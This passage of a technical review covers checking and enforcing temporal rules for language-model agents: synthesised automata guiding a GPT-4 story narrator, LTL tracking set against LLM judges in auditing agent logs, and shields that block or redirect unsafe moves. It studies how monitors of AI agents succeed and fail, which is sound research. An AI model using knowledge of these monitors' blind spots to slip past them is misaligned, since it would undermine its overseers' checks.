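The synthesised program has to meet the guarantees only if the assumptions hold. The assumption about caves is stronger than the one about markets. After a request for a market, the player must reach one eventually, and a market may also appear without a request. After a request for a cave, the player must be in one at the next step, and a cave may never appear otherwise. The ordering rule needs this stronger assumption because, if GPT-4 could write a cave passage at any time, it could do so on the first turn. No automaton could prevent that, so the specification would be unrealisable. The specification therefore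 assumes that GPT-4 never writes an unrequested cave passage, although this is the mistake the author most wants to avoid.

Each turn then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4, acting as evaluator, reads the latest passage and answers the yes-or-no questions. These answers are the labels.
2. The automaton combines the labels with its current state and selects a prompt modifier, which is a sentence such as "Compose a passage where the reader encounters a cave on their journey."
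3. GPT-4, acting as generator, receives the modifier along with standing instructions to write one paragraph of at most 100 words that stops just before a critical choice.
4. GPT-4 offers choices, the player picks one, and GPT-4 updates the summary of the story.

For the market-and-cave story, synthesis produced a program with five states. Four of them work like this, with descriptive names in place of numbers:

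| State | Labels on the latest passage | Request | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | neither place | market | Awaiting market |
| Awaiting market | neither place | market | Awaiting market |
| Awaiting market | market only | market | Ready for cave |
| Ready for cave | not cave | cave | Cave requested |
| Cave requested | cave only | market | Awaiting market |
| Cave requested | cave and market | market | Ready for cave |

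The automaton's state records whether the player has been to a market, so the generator needs neither the ordering rule nor a record of past visits. The table also shows that the formula does little to ensure good storytelling. After the player reaches a market, the program requests a second market passage before it allows a cave. Synthesis permits this because it looks for any program that satisfies the formula. Every request is for a market or a cave, so the player can choose what to do there but has little control over where the story goes next.

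### The comparison with plain instructions

Rothkopf and colleagues compared the automaton with a plain-text narrator, GPT-4 prompted at each turn with the rules in English, a summary of the story and the player's latest input. The basic rules required a town and a market before any cave. One additional rule required the story to begin in a forest, and another required a player in a cave who had made three safe choices to visit a town. They played 75 games of 20 passages with each narrator on each of four combinations of these rules, and counted any game with a violation as a failure.

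| Rules | States in automaton | Games without a violation, automaton | Games without a violation, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town and market before cave | 8 | 96.00% | 86.60% |
| The same, starting in a forest | 9 | 96.00% | 89.33% |
| Town and market before cave, with safe choices | 16 | 98.67% | 14.67% |
| All three | 17 | 97.33% | 16.00% |

The very low scores come mainly from counting. The plain-text narrator had to print the current number of safe choices at the top of each passage and raise it only when the player made a safe choice in a town. Its prompt included the current number and whether the player was in a town, but the narrator still raised the number at the wrong time or failed to update it consistently. If errors were equally likely at every turn, a success rate of 14.67% over 20 turns would mean an error rate of about 9% per turn. The automaton made no counting errors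 because its program adds one to a stored number.

Ordinary code could have done the same for the plain-text narrator. The temporal part of the safe-choice rule adds nothing here, because it requires only that the player eventually visit a town, and the basic specification already requires the player to keep visiting towns. A fairer comparison would have included a program that kept the count and prompted GPT-4 when it was time to send the player to a town.

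The gap is much smaller without the counting errors. Across all four tasks, 43 of the 300 plain-text games failed because of what the researchers call hallucinations, meaning a cave that came too early or an opening outside the forest, compared with 9 of the 300 games with the automaton. The first task alone is weak evidence, with about 10 failures against 3, but the pattern across the tasks makes it likely that the automaton helps.

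The same researchers also report that early caves rose from 13% of plain-text games on the first task to about 21% when they added the safe-choice rule, and they attribute the rise to the longer prompt. The difference is roughly six games, which could easily be chance. The totals also imply only about nine hallucination failures on the fourth task, which had the longest prompt.

The two narrators also had slightly different instructions. The English prompt said "After the player visits a town and a market, they must visit a cave", which sounds more urgent than the formula's requirement to reach a cave eventually. The plain-text narrator also relied on a summary that GPT-4 kept rewriting, and Shen and Li's cooking experiments showed how easily such notes lose facts. A line stating "town visited, market not yet visited" would have given it the information that the ordering rule depends on.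 *Elsewise* (2026) describes an authoring tool that stays closer to plain text. Writers express each rule as a condition and an effect in ordinary language. After every round, the system checks all the conditions against the conversation so far, and a language model steers the story towards the effect of any rule whose condition is met. The tool repeats the same cycle of evaluating and steering, but the model must work out from the conversation whether the player has ever been to a market.

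Formal rules have a clearer advantage when an author combines them. If two authors add conflicting requirements, synthesis shows that the combination is unrealisable before anyone plays, whereas GPT-4 would generate text from the contradictory prompt anyway. Rothkopf and colleagues say that writing all the TSL specifications took them less time than writing adequate prompts, but Santolucito, a co-author, is one of TSL's designers. *Guiding LLM Temporal Logic Generation with Explicit Separation of Data and Control* (Murphy, Holzer and colleagues, 2024), which has two of the same authors, describes writing temporal specifications as hard for all but the most expert users.

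### What the automaton can guarantee

Synthesis ensures that in every game the automaton always makes requests that fit the rules, given the labels it has received. The guarantee also requires each passage to match its request, which depends entirely on GPT-4.

All nine remaining failures were of the second kind. In each, either a cave appeared before the player had visited both a town and a market, or the first passage was not set in a forest. An early cave can appear because the generator adds one to a passage that was supposed to be about a market. It can also appear because the evaluator wrongly reports that the player has reached a market, so the automaton requests a cave that the rules still forbid. The automaton's log would then record a correct game. The published counts do not separate these two causes.

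The prompts can produce mismatches because the generator is asked for a passage in which the reader "encounters" a cave, while the evaluator is asked whether the character is "actively in" one. A passage that ends with the hero looking at a cave entrance meets the request but is labeled 0. This breaks the assumption that a requested cave appears at the next step, and the "Cave requested" state has no branch for it. The code as published would then neither request a new passage nor change state. Agreement between the generator and evaluator would also prove little, since both are GPT-4 and could make the same mistake.

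The automaton also only changes the prompt and labels the result afterwards, so unlike a shield, it cannot block a passage that breaks a rule. Rothkopf and colleagues mention that a monitor could check each response and have GPT-4 rewrite any that broke a rule before the player saw it. They suggest this for the plain-text narrator and did not test it, but it would help the automaton's narrator too.

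Some of the difficulty comes from having no game state apart from the text. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (2026) notes that a formal analysis of AI Dungeon, an earlier game that generates its story directly as text, would first have to reconstruct a state from what the game has written. The evaluator does this at every turn. The design in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) instead keeps an explicit world state. The player's command affects that state only through a separate component, which selects the operations to apply, and the player reads a description of what is perceptible. A program can then look up whether the player is in a market, although the description could still contradict the record.

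### Would a stronger model need the automaton?

The GPT-4 runs date from February 2024 or earlier, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison with a stronger model. The counting errors are the most likely to have disappeared, since several language models could already track their position in the long command lists of the Simon Says games.

*Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest later design. A language model converts a character's written profile into a state machine, and a smaller model answers yes-or-no questions that determine when the character changes state, such as from alert to combat. The current state guides the character's next response. On a benchmark of scenes from existing stories, GPT-4.1 scored 82.65 out of 100 for main characters with the state machine, 81.10 with the profile as plain text,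 and 81.70 with a running plot summary. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over all characters, the state machine raised the score from 57.16 with the plain-text profile to 62.77. This suggests that a stronger model gains less from the structure, though the benchmark measures whether characters act as they did in the original story, not whether a plot obeys rules.

Language models still break rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when nothing enforced the rules, tool-using agents built on leading commercial models of that time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an average compliance of about 81%.

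*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as narrators of 100 stories based on film plots. The rules included conditions that must stay true, events that must happen in a certain order, and goals. Another model played a hostile player who tried to rush or overturn the plot, and the test used fixed model prompts to check every response for conflicts. After 20 turns, the same length as the GPT-4 games, the best narrator, GPT-5.2, had kept only 42% of its stories free of conflicts. That figure is not comparable with the 86.60% above, because contradicted facts and ignored player actions also count as conflicts here, and the player was hostile. Over runs of up to 100 turns, 24% of GPT-5.2's stories had a conflict with the plot rules themselves.

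Ma and colleagues added a structured memory to the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In 100 stories, conflicts with the plot rules fell from 26 to 4, but cases in which the narrator ignored the player's actions rose from 13 to 38. The researchers suggest that the memory compressed the player's actions into summaries too abstract to respond to. They did not test an automaton, but one that chooses the next location every turn could have a similar effect, and a score that counts only broken rules would not reveal it.

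## Detecting broken rules: formula tracking against language-model judges

The automaton in the cave-and-market story recorded what its evaluator reported, which could differ from what the player read. Finding out whether a finished game followed its rules requires a separate check of the log. One common way is to give a language model the log and the rules and ask which moves broke which rule. Another is to write the rules in LTL and track the formulas through the log, using a language model only to supply the labels. Alamdari and colleagues found that formula tracking detected violations more reliably than the language-model judge in all three environments they tested.

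### How TRAC audits a log

Their algorithm, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it also works on models whose internals are secret. After every move it does the following:

1. TRAC labels the step and progresses the formula for each rule.
2. If the formula has changed, TRAC adds the step to a record called a witness. The entry holds the step number, the input, the output, the labels and the new residual formula.
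3. TRAC reports a verdict of violated, satisfied or undecided, together with the witness.

TRAC audits a finished game by replaying the log one step at a time. A human reviewer can then see from the witness which moves led to the verdict, and the witness's labels make a mistaken verdict fairly easy to trace.

A formula that has progressed to false stays false, so the basic version reports only the first violation of each rule and can't distinguish an agent that drops five objects from one that drops a single object. One labelling mistake would also leave a rule marked as broken for the rest of the game. Alamdari and colleagues therefore added a variant that resets after each violation or satisfaction: it restores the original formula, clears the witness and continues from the next step. They used this variant for the audit and as the basis of a version that predicts violations and tries to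 prevent them.

Basic TRAC is provably sound if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a wrong proposition or misses a relevant one. Every verdict of violated or satisfied is then correct, however the game continues. The proof relies on Bauer and Falcone's result about progression, so the guarantee does not cover undecided verdicts. Nor does the theorem guarantee that the formula matches the intended meaning of the English rule.

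### Rules for a kitchen and a laboratory

In TextWorld, the agents had to prepare a meal under four rules:

- After taking an item, examine it on the next step.
- Take the knife only if you will chop, slice or dice something within the next four steps.
- Do not drop anything.
- Do not leave the kitchen.

In ScienceWorld, the task was to use a thermometer, with five rules:

- After opening a door, go through it on the next step.
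- After entering a room, look around on the next step.
- Do not look around twice in a row.
- Go only to the living room, the kitchen and the hallway.
- Measure the temperature of substance B before putting it into a box.

The third environment, Trucks, is a delivery-planning problem from an international planning competition. It has 20 packages and 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1, loading package 5 at most once, and filling the truck from back to front.

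Some of these rules have short formulas. The ban on dropping things is ALWAYS NOT drop-item, and the thermometer rule has the same WEAK UNTIL form as chopping before frying. The knife rule is harder to formalize because it has a deadline. The paper states it only in English, so the formula below is a reconstruction. In it, the proposition cut is true at any step where the player chops, slices or dices something.

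```
within(1) = cut
within(n) = cut OR NEXT within(n−1)

K = ALWAYS (take-knife IMPLIES NEXT within(4))
```

Written out, within(4) is cut OR NEXT (cut OR NEXT (cut OR NEXT cut)). If the player cuts something, this part progresses to true. If not, it progresses to within(3), then within(2), then within(1), and finally to false. The formula therefore works as a countdown:

| Step | Compliant play | Residual formula | Violating play | Residual formula |
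|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take knife | within(4) AND K | take knife | within(4) AND K |
| 2 | examine knife | within(3) AND K | examine knife | within(3) AND K |
| 3 | take potato | within(2) AND K | open fridge | within(2) AND K |
| 4 | examine potato | within(1) AND K | take potato | within(1) AND K |
| 5 | chop potato | K | examine potato | false (violated) |
| 6 | | | chop potato | K (after the reset) |

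In the first play the potato is on the counter, and in the second it is in the fridge. Both players follow the rule about examining what they take, which uses two of the four steps, so opening the fridge makes the second player late. The second player would have been on time if they had fetched the potato before the knife. If the log ended at step 3, TRAC would leave the rule undecided, but under the finite-trace meaning of NEXT, the rule would be broken.

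A few lines of code with a counter could also enforce this rule. The audit therefore compares a language model's judgement with a program that applies the rules exactly. It does not show that the program needs LTL.

### The audit

Alamdari and colleagues collected logs from several language-model agents. Each agent's prompt contained the goal and the rules, but the agents sometimes broke the rules anyway. The researchers then compared four ways of finding the violations:

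- A zero-shot judge received the log and the rules in English, and had to mark every action as compliant or name the rules it broke.
- A few-shot judge also received one to three examples for each rule, showing an agent keeping it or breaking it.
- A few-shot judge with labels also received the propositions that were true at each step, taken from the game's real state, with an instruction to trust them.
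- TRAC with reset used a language model as its labelling function. The model had to decide whether an action made a given proposition true, and progression did the rest.

The models ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B, with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers measured each method's F1 score, averaged over 40 runs. F1 combines precision (the share of reported cases that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the method reports), and is high only if both are high.

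TRAC with a language-model labeller scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small labelling model, it did at least as well as the largest models used as judges, at a much lower cost. The judges missed real violations and also flagged moves that broke no rule.

Giving the judges perfect labels, so that they no longer had to recognise individual facts, did not reliably improve their scores. Alamdari and colleagues infer that the judges mainly struggled to reason about patterns over time. That is plausible, but the prompt may have contributed. It instructed the judge to attribute a violation to the action that caused it, while the knife rule required reporting the violation at the fourth step and no earlier. A judge could reasonably blame the action of taking the knife instead.

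As labellers, the same models did much better, at least in the two text-based environments:

| Labelling model | TextWorld | ScienceWorld | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

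Model size made little difference, except that the smallest model was worse in TextWorld. Most propositions in TextWorld and ScienceWorld can be read directly from a command such as "drop carrot". In Trucks, some rules depend on whether part of the truck is free, which a labeller can work out only from all the earlier loading and unloading. That probably explains why every model got more than a fifth of the labels wrong in Trucks. TRAC still beat the judges there, so its advantage did not depend on near-perfect labels, although labelling errors can accumulate over a long game.

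Labelling is easier when an agent acts through software tools instead of typed sentences. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores finished runs against temporal formulas whose propositions come from the recorded tool calls, so no model has to infer whether a call took place. Its formulas can also refer to every item of a kind, as in "every file read is eventually written back". Plain LTL can't do this, so checking that a player examined the same item they took requires separate propositions for each item in the kitchen.

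### Random animals, shapes and colours

To find out what makes temporal rules hard for a judge, Alamdari and colleagues also tested language models on random sequences of events. Each event had an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, as in "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer." The labels are obvious in these sequences, and a model cannot use its knowledge of kitchens to guess what happens next. The model had to say whether the whole sequence satisfied a rule. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers did not run TRAC on this test because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

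The simpler of the two rules used, EVENTUALLY (A AND NEXT EVENTUALLY B), requires A at some point and B at a later one. The complex rule was shaped like a tree. A small version requires a toucan, then either a crane or a pelican, and then a deer. The full version branches four times and allows 16 paths, all ending in the same event.

| What the researchers varied | Simple rule | Tree-shaped rule |
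|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 | Smaller models began to slip at a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined as well; smaller models fell to chance |
| Number of rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, most noticeably for smaller models | Frontier models declined as well |
| Number of things described at each step | Smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined as well |

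The table does not cleanly separate the causes of the decline. The sequences grew longer as the gap increased, so the decline could come from the amount of text as much as from the distance between events. In the test of several tree-shaped rules at once, the typical gap was about 23 steps with one rule but 117 with five, so wider gaps could explain some of the drop. Neither problem changes the practical conclusion that judges become less reliable on long logs with complicated rules.

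A further experiment tested whether the wording of the rule caused the models' errors. The researchers gave the models seven patterns, from "the color is always red" to the full tree, each in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added. No version reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns.

In one of the seven patterns, the informal wording was that whenever a square appears, "a fox should not appear until a circle appears". The formula used the strong UNTIL, so a sequence with a square and no later circle broke the rule even if no fox ever appeared. Only the precise wording made this explicit. But the precise wording did not help the judges in general, which suggests that such misunderstandings were not their main problem. Rewording the formula had made little difference to LTL-GATA either. In both studies, the gain came from a program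 that updated the formula, and having a formula to read had little effect.

### An answer key made by TRAC

The audit's answer key came from TRAC itself, using the reset and labels that a program read from the game's true state. TRAC with a language-model labeller used the same formulas and algorithm, so it could differ from the key only through wrong labels. The judges worked from the English rules, so where a formula and its English version disagreed, a judge could be marked wrong for applying the English correctly.

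The reset can cause such disagreements. Suppose the formula for the examining rule is ALWAYS (take-item IMPLIES NEXT examine-item), and a player takes four ingredients in a row without examining any. The second, third and fourth moves all break the English rule. TRAC reports the second move and restores the formula, which starts again at the third move with no record that the second move also took something. It therefore misses the third move and reports the fourth. A judge that flags all three moves is right, but the scoring would count its flag on the third move as a false alarm. Taking several ingredients in a row is normal in a cooking game, though it is unclear how often this happened in the audited logs.

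Ordering rules can also cause the opposite error, a false report of a violation. Measuring substance B satisfies the thermometer rule, and the reset then brings the rule back into force. If the label for measuring is true only during the measurement, TRAC will report a violation when the player puts the substance into the box, even though the player acted in the right order. Keeping the label true after the measurement prevents this. A label for "took an item on the previous move" would similarly fix the examining rule.

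In the random-event tests, which had no resets, the frontier models were accurate on the simple rule even when hundreds of steps separated the events. The kitchen rules are about as simple, and none depends on events more than four steps ahead. This makes it more likely that some of the frontier judges' errors in the kitchen came from the scoring, or from having to give a verdict on every move in a single line.

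*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still found a large gap between formula checking and a language-model judge, using independent labels. It studied agents that use "skills", which are packages of tools with written rules, such as validating a file before another tool uses it. Claude Opus 4.6 translates the rules into temporal policies, and a logic solver checks the recorded tool calls against them. The study compared this system with the same model judging the whole log. People labelled the 152 runs by hand, 72 as violations.

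| Method | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal policies and solver | 69 | 8 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 | 76.8% |

The judge raised slightly fewer false alarms but missed a third of the violations. The sample may favour the solver, since the researchers first used a language model to select runs whose documentation contained an enforceable policy. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which a single action usually reveals the violation, the two methods scored almost the same, at 94.2% and 94.1%. This supports the idea that judges do worst when a violation depends on several events. On a second benchmark of mostly single-action violations, the judge raised 41 false alarms and the solver 4, which fits the idea less well.

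Li and colleagues also ran their system without the details of each tool call, such as which file a command had changed, and its F1 score fell to 70.2%, below the judge's. An exact check of temporal order is of little use if the labels omit the details the rule depends on.

*FormalJudge* (2026) reports a similar ranking with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The judge did better with a structured record of the run than with raw text, but a formal check was still more accurate. The judge could get every fact right, such as the budget and the total cost, and still miss a condition that connected them.

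### Newer models, and judges with tools

The audit used models from 2024 and 2025, without tools. Later models do better but still make mistakes when they follow a long sequence by reasoning alone.

The closest test to formula tracking is *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025). It gave each model the complete rules of an automaton built from a temporal-logic specification, along with a sequence of inputs, and asked for every state and output. An automaton-based monitor with perfect labels does the same task, and a short program would get every sequence right. DeepSeek R1 got 96.0% of the steps right and 88.0% of the sequences entirely right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 74.3% of the sequences entirely right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 33.2%. These figures are lower bounds, because an answer in the wrong format scored zero.

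The same models did far worse when Holzer and colleagues asked which earlier inputs had been necessary for a particular output. On steps where at least one input was necessary, the best model identified the right set about a third of the time. An auditor who wants to know why a rule was broken has to answer much the same question. TRAC's witness gives a partial answer. It lists every step that changed the formula and no others, but some of those steps may not have mattered.

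*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill, working out from a list of facts how events overlap or follow one another. An answer counted only if every step of the reasoning was valid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 83%, while GPT-5-mini fell from 93.5% with three events to 72.5% with 16. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used real logs from coding agents. Recent language-model judges agreed closely with human annotators on several narrow checks, such as whether the agent had exhausted its resources, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions through a long log.

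Search tools make some language-model judges more accurate and others less so. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from recordings of computer use, typically about 120 steps long, if the user's request had been fulfilled. On the harder recordings, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the whole recording at once and 80.9% when it could search the recording with a coding agent's tools. Qwen 3.6 27B's score fell from 77.6% to 70.4% with the same change. Many of the failures in these recordings were wrong details, such as a pentagon where the user had asked for a triangle, so the results reflect skill at finding evidence more than skill at reasoning over time.

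None of these studies had a language model read the English rules, write a checking program and run it on the log, which may be the strongest alternative to a hand-written formula. Alamdari and colleagues mention code written by language models as future work. For the knife rule, the program would need little more than a counter, which current models can easily write, and it would apply the rule as consistently as TRAC does. It would still need correct labels, and someone would have to check that the code expresses the intended rule, which may be harder than checking a one-line formula.

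## Blocking and redirecting moves in a kitchen game and a science simulation

A shield acts before a command reaches the game, whereas an audit finds broken rules only after the game is over. The shield blocks commands that would break a rule immediately or leave the agent no way to comply later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield for agents that learn from rewards. The method needs a model of the environment, which an agent in a text-based game rarely has. The intervening version of TRAC works without such a model by sampling the agent's likely next moves and intervening when too many of the samples break a rule.

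### Computing which moves to permit

A shield needs the rule, written as an automaton that enters an error state when play breaks the rule, and a model of what each action can lead to. The model can be coarse and ignore anything that doesn't affect the rule, but it must include every outcome that can really occur.

The rule has to be a safety rule, meaning that every violation happens at a definite step and no later move can undo it. ALWAYS NOT potato-is-sliced and the knife rule from the audit are safety rules, but EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed is not.

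The computation works backwards from the violations:

1. Combine the model with the automaton, so that each state records both the situation in the game and the status of the rule.
2. Mark every state in which the rule is already broken as lost.
3. Mark a state as lost if every available action could lead to a lost state. Repeat until no further state qualifies.
4. In each remaining state, permit the actions that cannot lead to a lost state, whatever the environment does in reply.

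Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses replies. The states that remain form the winning region W, from which the agent can keep the rule forever against any replies:

```
permitted(s) = { a : every state that a can lead to from s is in W }
W = the largest set of states with no broken rule
    in which permitted(s) is never empty
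```

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Its valve lets in up to two litres per second and, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close. The shield therefore blocks opening it above 93 litres, whereas an ordinary monitor might report nothing until the overflow. The combined game for this small problem has 602 states.

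A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank its actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. But if the tank does something the model rules out, the shield enters a state in which it permits every action.

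### A knife in one room and a potato in another

Two of the kitchen rules from the audit show why a shield has to look ahead. The player must cut something within four steps of taking the knife, and must never leave the kitchen. Suppose the knife is on the kitchen table, but the only ingredient, a potato, is in the pantry next door. Suppose also that the player has only three commands: look, take knife, and go to pantry.

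Each state only has to record whether the player has taken the knife and how many steps are left. A one-step check rejects a command only if it breaks a rule immediately.

| State | "look" leads to | "take knife" leads to | "go to pantry" leads to | One-step check permits | Shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife on the table | the same state | 4 steps left | violation | look, take knife | look |
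| 4 steps left | 3 steps left | not available | violation | look | (never reached) |
| 3 steps left | 2 steps left | not available | violation | look | (never reached) |
| 2 steps left | 1 step left | not available | violation | look | (never reached) |
| 1 step left | violation | not available | violation | nothing | (never reached) |

The bottom state is lost because both of its commands break a rule. The state above it is also lost, since looking leads to a lost state and leaving breaks a rule. The same reasoning applies to each state up to the one with four steps left. Only the first state is in the winning region, because the player can keep looking around there forever. Taking the knife leads out of that region, so the shield forbids it.

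The one-step check permits taking the knife, and four steps later the player has no permitted command left. Progression and automata built from the formula alone have the same weakness because neither accounts for what the kitchen contains. *LogicGuard* (2025) describes a checker for language-model agents in Minecraft and household simulations that compares each state and proposed action with an automaton built from LTL rules. In this kitchen, such a checker would let the player take the knife unless someone had added a rule like (NOT take-knife) WEAK UNTIL ingredient-is-in-kitchen. With that rule, a one-step check would do as well as the shield, but whoever wrote the rule would have to notice the trap first.

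If the potato is on the kitchen counter instead, and the player has to pick it up before cutting it, the shield permits taking the knife. The shield lets the player waste steps as long as the player can still comply, so with three steps left and no potato in hand, the player may still look around. With two steps left, the shield permits only taking the potato, and with one step left, only cutting it.

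### What text-based games make easy and hard

Choice-based games suit shields. The game already lists the available commands, so a preemptive shield only has to delete some of them. GATA and LTL-GATA score every listed command, and a post-posed shield can use that kind of ranking. The game also waits between moves, which gives the shield time to compute. In TextWorld, the outcome of each command is certain, and the game's own record could supply a complete model. But a program with a complete model could plan the whole meal itself, so a shield is more useful for an agent that knows only part of the game.

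Such an agent may not know what a command does. If it has never used the oven, it cannot tell whether cooking a potato there will fry or roast it. A cautious shield has to allow for both outcomes, so it may block a harmless command. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) applies the same safety game to environments whose inner workings are unknown, where a shield can be no more reliable than its model.

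When an agent can type free-form commands, a shield that can predict the effect of "take potato" must also recognise "grab the spud" as the same command before the game replies. Blocking every unfamiliar command would be safe but would stop the agent from discovering commands it needs. A language model could first translate each input into a known command, but a wrong translation could let a forbidden move through.

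Rooms and containers also hide things. Before the player opens the fridge, nobody but the game knows whether the potato is inside it.

### Shielding with part of the game hidden

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, handle hidden facts by tracking every state the environment could be in, given the actions and observations so far. This set is known as the belief support. After an action a and an observation z, the set B becomes:

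```
B' = { s' : a can lead from some state in B to s',
            and z is a possible observation in s' }
```

The update requires the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The shield then works as before, but with sets of states instead of single states. It permits an action only if the agent can still comply from every set that could result.

Suppose the potato is either in the closed kitchen fridge or in the pantry. If it is in the fridge, the player can take the knife, open the fridge, take the potato and cut it in time. If it is in the pantry, taking the knife is a mistake the player cannot repair. Both possibilities are in the set, so the shield forbids taking the knife. It permits opening the fridge, which breaks no rule. If the potato is there, the pantry is removed from the set and the shield permits taking the knife. Otherwise, the knife remains forbidden. The agent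 therefore has to check the fridge before it can take the knife, although neither rule mentions a fridge.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves that if the agent can win from a set of possible states, it can also win from any smaller set within it. Learning more about the game therefore never makes the shield stricter. The disadvantage is that the shield ignores how likely each state is, so it blocks the knife whether the chance that the potato is in the pantry is 1% or 99%.

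Carr and colleagues prove that, for pure prohibitions, the model only needs to include every transition that can really happen, even if it also includes some that cannot. A model that allows for an ingredient in any closed container would meet this condition. Extra transitions make the shield more cautious but no less safe, while a missing one removes the guarantee. If the specification also includes a goal, the model must contain exactly the possible transitions, because a route to the goal that exists only in the model could lead the agent into a dead end.

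If three ingredients could each be in any of ten places, there are 1,000 possible arrangements and, in principle, almost 2^1000 sets of arrangements, although a real game would reach only a tiny fraction of those sets. Finding a winning strategy for a goal combined with prohibitions is EXPTIME-complete, so the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Carr and colleagues say practical methods exist, and they tested shields on several standard problems with hidden states and rare rewards.

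In those tests, Carr and colleagues also gave some unshielded agents the set of possible states. These agents learned faster than agents without that information but still made unsafe choices, and even fully trained agents sometimes behaved unsafely without a shield. Shielded agents were safe from the first step of training and often learned faster, because they spent no time on forbidden actions.

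Other systems use shields inside a planner that searches ahead by simulating play. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) removes unsafe actions either before the search or during it, when a simulated outcome leaves the winning region. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also tracks the set of possible states without using their probabilities.

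All these methods assume that observations are incomplete but true, whereas a language-model labeller can be wrong. If it reports a potato in an empty fridge, the shield removes the true state from its set of possible states, and the guarantee no longer applies. The designer could include labelling errors in the model, so that an empty fridge remains possible after such a report. But if any label might be wrong, no report can rule anything out, and the shield would forbid the knife for the whole game.

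A workable shield would probably have to accept a small chance of error. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes this approach to a different problem, the uncertain movements of other agents. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that surrounds each prediction with a region meant to contain the truth with a chosen probability. At every step, it uses these regions to compute a new shield that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. A text-game labeller could similarly return a set of plausible labels instead of one, but this would help only if the labeller's errors were regular enough to estimate in advance.

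### Why blocking cannot get the meal cooked

In the kitchen with the distant potato, the shield allows the agent only one command, looking around, so the agent obeys both rules forever and never eats. The meal is impossible in that kitchen, but the agent could also never eat when the potato is on the counter. It could look around for the whole game, and the shield would not block it because no single look would make EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed false.

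Under Carr and colleagues' definition, a shield for prohibitions alone may end up blocking every action. They therefore compute shields for a goal and prohibitions together, which keep the agent out of dead ends from which it could no longer reach the goal. The agent is still certain to reach the goal only if its behaviour is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it also tries every permitted action infinitely often. A language model that tends to repeat the same command may not be fair. The result also puts no limit on how long reaching the goal takes, so even a fair agent may run out of moves in a text game with a limit of 100.

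A move limit turns the goal into a safety rule, because "Eat the meal within 100 moves" is definitely broken once move 100 passes without a meal. A shield could enforce this rule by blocking every wasted move once the agent had just enough moves left to finish. But it would have to compute how many moves the meal still required from every state, and a program that could do that could play the game itself.

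The practical alternative to blocking alone is to redirect the agent as well. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that tool-using agents may keep attempting blocked actions unless the shield also suggests a permitted next step.

### Estimating the risk by sampling

The version of TRAC that predicts and prevents violations needs no model of the game. It uses the same labelling and progression as the audit, but applies them to moves that the agent might make. At the start of each turn it does the following:

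1. A language model writes several possible continuations of the game, each three moves long.
2. TRAC labels the moves and progresses each rule's formula through every continuation.
3. For each rule, TRAC takes the share of continuations that contain a violation as the estimated risk.
4. If the risk reaches a set threshold, TRAC intervenes in the agent's next move.

With m sampled continuations, the estimate is:

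```
risk of breaking the rule within 3 steps
    ≈ (number of continuations that break it) / m
```

Alamdari and colleagues tested three interventions:

- Resampling generates five candidate outputs and selects the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- A reminder adds the residual formula to the prompt, in plain English, and instructs the agent to double-check that its response complies.
- Switching hands the move to a copy of the same model that receives the past actions and the rules but not the task. Its only instruction is to choose an action that obeys the rules.

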